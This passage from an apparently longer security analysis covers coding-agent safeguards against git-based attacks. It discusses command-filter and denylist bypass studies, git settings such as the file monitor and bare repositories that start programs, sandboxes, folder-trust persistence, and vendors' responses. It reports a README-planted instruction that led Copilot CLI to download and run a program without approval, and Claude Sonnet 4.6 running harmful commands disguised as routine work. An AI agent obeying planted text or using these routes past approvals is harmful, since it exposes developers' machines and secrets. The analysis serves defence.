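Claude Code and Cursor also ask the user when they can't parse a command. That helps with strange syntax, but `git status` is easy to parse even in a folder that contains a hidden repository, so it wouldn't trigger the question. Asking also works only if someone is there to read the question and answer it.

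### Two studies of command filters

Adversa AI's *GuardFall* tested eleven open-source agents and found that ten could run a harmful command without an effective check. The researchers started with Hermes Agent and added ten others that were popular on GitHub in May 2026. If an agent had a command filter, they took the filter from the published source code and tested commands on it directly. They then ran complete agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a protected test environment.

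The ten agents failed in different ways:

- Three had filters that largely failed. The one in opencode let through 16 of 16 test commands, and goose's let through 22 of 23.
- Two had more careful filters. Cline's let through 2 of 13 commands in one configuration and 8 of 13 in another.
- The other five either had no such filter or relied on a container, an isolated environment that users could turn off.

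An agent that asks about every command still counts among the ten if it has a mode that stops asking, so "ten of eleven" is not the failure rate of command filters. Adversa AI states that an attack requires both that the model propose the command and that somebody has turned on automatic execution or turned off the container. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests but sometimes complied when the same command looked like routine project work.

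Continue was the exception. Its filter automatically approved none of 21 test commands. In a live test of 24 commands, its default mode in a code editor blocked or asked about all of them. The automatic mode of its command-line version blocked only the six on its list of forbidden commands, and the other 18 ran or would have run. Most of Continue's protection therefore came from asking a person.

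Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, studied denylists that people had written for their own projects. They collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub (1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex), which contained 13,332 rules in total. Their program, ShellSieve, searched for commands that could do what a denylist seemed intended to prevent. It covered seven file operations, including reading, deleting and copying.

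ShellSieve worked in three steps:

1. A language model read the documentation of each command on a standard Debian Linux system and suggested how the command might perform one of the seven operations.
2. The program ran each suggestion in a sandbox and checked the result. For a read, it checked whether a secret marker from the file appeared in the output.
3. If a suggestion failed, the model got the error message and could try again, up to five times.

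The whole run took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the denylists that blocked one way of performing it left another way open. The owner of a denylist would have had to add an average of 217 commands to block file reading completely, but only three to block changes to a file's permissions.

These figures probably understate the number of gaps, because the model can't list every method and the study left out network operations. But they may overstate how often a denylist fails to do what its owner wants, because Chen and Lin inferred each owner's purpose from the rules without asking anybody. Someone who blocks the usual delete command may only want to keep the model from deleting files by accident, and an incomplete rule does that reasonably well.

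The study looked at whole commands rather than git options, but one result is relevant to git. Commands that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as evidence that people leave versatile commands off denylists because they need them. The result doesn't prove this motive, since a versatile command also has more chances to get past a list. But the explanation fits git well, because few developers could work with an agent that refused every git command.

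Chen and Lin call the denylist the "load-bearing" part of command approval because users approve 93% of prompts. That figure also comes from Anthropic, and it is as weak a sign of carelessness as the 97% figure.

### Protecting `.git` under any name

Write protection blocks changes to a hook no matter which command attempts them, so the sandbox doesn't have to judge commands. But it must recognise the repository's internal files. Git lets a project keep those files in a folder with another name and point to it, and Cursor's path-based rules missed that case. Cohen and colleagues report that Cursor patched the flaw in version 3.0.0.

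A path rule is therefore also a list that can be incomplete, but it is much shorter than a list of every dangerous command. It inconveniences developers little except when an agent has to commit.

### A test of two git settings

Write protection doesn't help if the `.git` directory already contained malicious settings when it arrived. The agent has to stop git from applying them, and two of git's own settings might do this. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* compares the two in a small test. grith sells software that supervises agents from the operating system, so it benefits if other safeguards look weak, but the test is easy to repeat.

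The tester set up a folder with an ordinary `.git` directory and pointed its file-monitor setting at a harmless program that creates a marker file when run. On 9 September 2026, the tester ran `git status` in that folder three times, using git 2.43.0 on Ubuntu.

| Configuration | Did the program start? |
|---|---|
| Git's defaults | Yes |
| `safe.bareRepository` set to `explicit` | Yes |
| File-monitor setting blanked for that command | No |

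The second result matches Git's documentation, since the folder wasn't a bare repository. The tester also put the hostile setting in a hidden bare repository, and git refused to use it. So the bare-repository setting helps against a hidden repository in a clone, as in the Copilot CLI case. Blanking the file monitor helps against an archive that contains its own `.git`, as in GitSpawn.

grith describes `safe.bareRepository` as the fix "everyone cites". Yet the same post remarks that none of the GitSpawn coverage its writer had read mentioned the setting, so it's unclear how many people had relied on it for the wrong attack.

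The tester also searched the program files of installed agents for the two settings. Three Claude Code versions, from 2.1.263 to 2.1.266, contained text that sets `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit`, blanks the file-monitor setting and turns off the hooks folder. Codex 0.153.4 contained neither of the first two settings, although OpenAI had fixed the reported file-monitor flaw long before. grith concludes that OpenAI blocked one attack route while Anthropic protects every git call. The search is weak evidence for both claims. Text in a program file doesn't show when the program uses it, and OpenAI may have fixed the flaw in a way the search can't detect.

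### What overriding settings costs, and what it can miss

When an agent blanks the file-monitor setting, git loses the speed the monitor provides, even where the developer set it up deliberately. Most projects are small enough that nobody would notice. In large projects, the slowdown may now affect more people. GitLab reports that git 2.55 brought the built-in monitor to Linux, where developers previously had to supply their own helper program.

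Disabling the hooks folder has no downside when an agent only runs `git status`. If a vendor also disabled it for commits, the developer's own pre-commit checks would stop running.

An override passed on the command line protects only the git calls that the agent adds it to. grith found evidence of overrides in the git calls that Claude Code makes for itself, but these may not cover a `git status` that the model proposes. Copilot CLI passes its overrides through environment variables, which normally reach every git process that the agent starts, including one started by a search tool.

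Any list of overrides can also go out of date. According to Linuxiac's *Git 2.54 Released With New git history Command*, git has accepted hooks defined in configuration files, as well as scripts in a hooks folder, since April 2026. A vendor whose protection predates that release would have to check that it still covers every hook.

### Git's own default will change

The protection in `safe.bareRepository` is still optional because the setting defaults to `all`. The Git project's *Upcoming breaking changes* lists a switch of the default to `explicit` in Git 3.0.

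Schindelin submitted the change in April (*safe.bareRepository*, 2026), partly because some terminals automatically run `git status` when a developer enters a folder. Ordinary repositories, extra worktrees and submodules (repositories that a project includes on purpose) will work as before.

The stricter default mainly inconveniences people who run git inside a bare repository without naming the repository, probably mostly server administrators. In an older mailing list exchange with Hamano, a developer worried that such a default would break many legitimate uses of this kind. Anyone affected can restore the old behaviour by setting the value to `all` in their global or system configuration.

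In June 2026 Git 3.0 still had no release date. Developers agreed on a schedule at a meeting in Lisbon. According to GitLab, they plan to release version 2.98 in December 2026, then 2.99 and 3.0 together in spring 2027. Version 2.99 will have the same features as 3.0 without the breaking changes, so people who stay on it should keep the old default. The new default may also take years to reach everyone. The Ubuntu machine in the September test ran git 2.43.0, although version 2.56 came out that month.

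The new default in Git 3.0 should protect users of any agent from hidden bare repositories. The list of changes for that version doesn't include the file-monitor setting, however, so an ordinary repository from a zip archive will be as dangerous as it is now.

### Confining what git starts

A sandbox limits what a program launched by a dangerous option or setting can do, so it doesn't need to recognise the option or setting itself. This makes it the broadest of the six fixes, provided that git runs inside it. A hook that the developer later triggers from an ordinary terminal runs outside the sandbox, as did the startup commands in GitSpawn.

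Cohen and colleagues criticise sandboxes that allow everything except a list of forbidden operations, because the vendor then has to anticipate every dangerous feature of the operating system. They also warn about background services with more rights than the agent, since a sandboxed program that can reach such a service may be able to use it to do what the sandbox forbids.

Adversa AI considers a container sound when the user can throw away everything in it. This standard suits a build job better than a developer's laptop, where the agent is meant to change files the developer wants to keep. Both container-based agents in its survey had a documented mode that ran commands directly on the host machine.

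grith's product puts the limits underneath the agent, on every program that the agent starts, directly or indirectly. In a second test, a program started by `git status` tried to copy a decoy private key. The product refused two of its operations and paused two others, including the reading of the key, until a person decided. The question named the private key, which tells the user far more than an approval prompt for `git status` would. The user could still give the wrong answer, though, and the tester ran this test with only one agent.

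### "Best-effort" controls

Several vendors warn users not to depend on the controls that these attacks bypass. Cursor calls its allowlist best-effort, and Microsoft says much the same about automatic approval in VS Code.

The studies of command filters suggest that this description is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether a particular bypass is a flaw. A vendor can still fix a control it doesn't guarantee, as Cursor did when it published a CVE and a fix for the altered-variable attack that bypassed its allowlist. The risk for users is that a vendor may instead leave a bypass unfixed and point to the warning.

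Google downgraded two Antigravity reports from Pillar but still accepted them as valid security vulnerabilities. In one case, it explained that an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository containing an injected instruction. That is a reasonable argument about how likely an attack is.

### GitHub's answer to PromptArmor

PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes a command-checking flaw in Copilot CLI that isn't specific to git. PromptArmor reported it on 25 February 2026, and GitHub closed the report the next day. GitHub confirmed the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". It added that it might make the feature stricter later and that the report didn't qualify for a reward.

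GitHub gave no further reasons in the reply that PromptArmor published. The company may have considered the attack unlikely because it works only if the model follows text planted by a stranger. It also had no obligation to treat every gap in a convenience feature as urgent.

PromptArmor argues that the flaw bypassed a promised protection. Copilot CLI tells users that it runs commands with their permission, and according to its documentation, access to outside addresses needs approval. The researchers confirmed that an ordinary download triggered an approval prompt. They then showed that an injected instruction in a project's README could lead Copilot CLI to download and run a program without asking for approval, when the user had only asked for help with the newly cloned project.

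GitHub's later decisions make its answer harder to defend. It published an advisory for the hidden-repository flaw in the same product. The other Copilot CLI advisory from 2026 covers commands hidden inside "read-only" ones, which is very close to what PromptArmor reported. GitHub may have had technical reasons for treating the reports differently, but it hasn't given any publicly. PromptArmor doesn't name a version that fixes the flaw it reported.

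### How long does trust in a folder last?

In February 2026 the security company Mindgard published *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, which reports the same behaviour in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. After a user has trusted a folder, if somebody changes settings there that can start programs, the agent loads the new settings without asking the user again.

All three vendors confirmed the behaviour and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI gave it the lowest of five priority levels, and Google marked it as intended behaviour.

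| Vendors' reason | Mindgard's reply |
|---|---|
| Trusting a folder includes trusting its later contents (all three) | The question doesn't mention future changes, and people who join the project later benefit from trust given before they arrived |
| Teams check changes through pull requests and code review (Anthropic) | A reviewer can miss one changed word among forty files, or not know that the setting starts a program |
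| Asking after every change would cause approval fatigue (OpenAI) | These settings rarely change, so the question would be rare |
| Several tools might all ask about the same change (OpenAI) | The tools do need to coordinate, but that doesn't justify leaving out the check |

Mindgard proposes that an agent store a fingerprint of the relevant files when the user first approves them. If the fingerprint has changed by the next session, the agent would show what changed and who changed it, then ask for approval again. Codex already calculates such a fingerprint for other purposes. Cursor made a similar change in 2025, after a researcher showed that approving a helper program covered its name but not the command used to run it. Cursor treated this flaw as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-54136, with a severity score of 7.2. VS Code also asks for approval again when a helper program's configuration changes.

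The vendors have a better argument against a second trust question than fatigue. Somebody who can change a project's settings can usually also change its tests and build scripts, which developers run without reading each time, so a second question wouldn't stop a hostile colleague who used that route. But it would protect a developer who only opens the agent and runs nothing, and it would probably interrupt people very little. Mindgard estimates that developers would see no prompts in an ordinary week, though a project whose hook scripts change often would produce more. Cursor and VS Code already ask, which suggests that the interruptions are tolerable.

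Mindgard's proposal would need to go further to cover git, because the agents would fingerprint only the files that configure them, not `.git/config`. A git setting changed after the user trusted the folder would still take effect at the next `git status`, unless the agent also overrode it.
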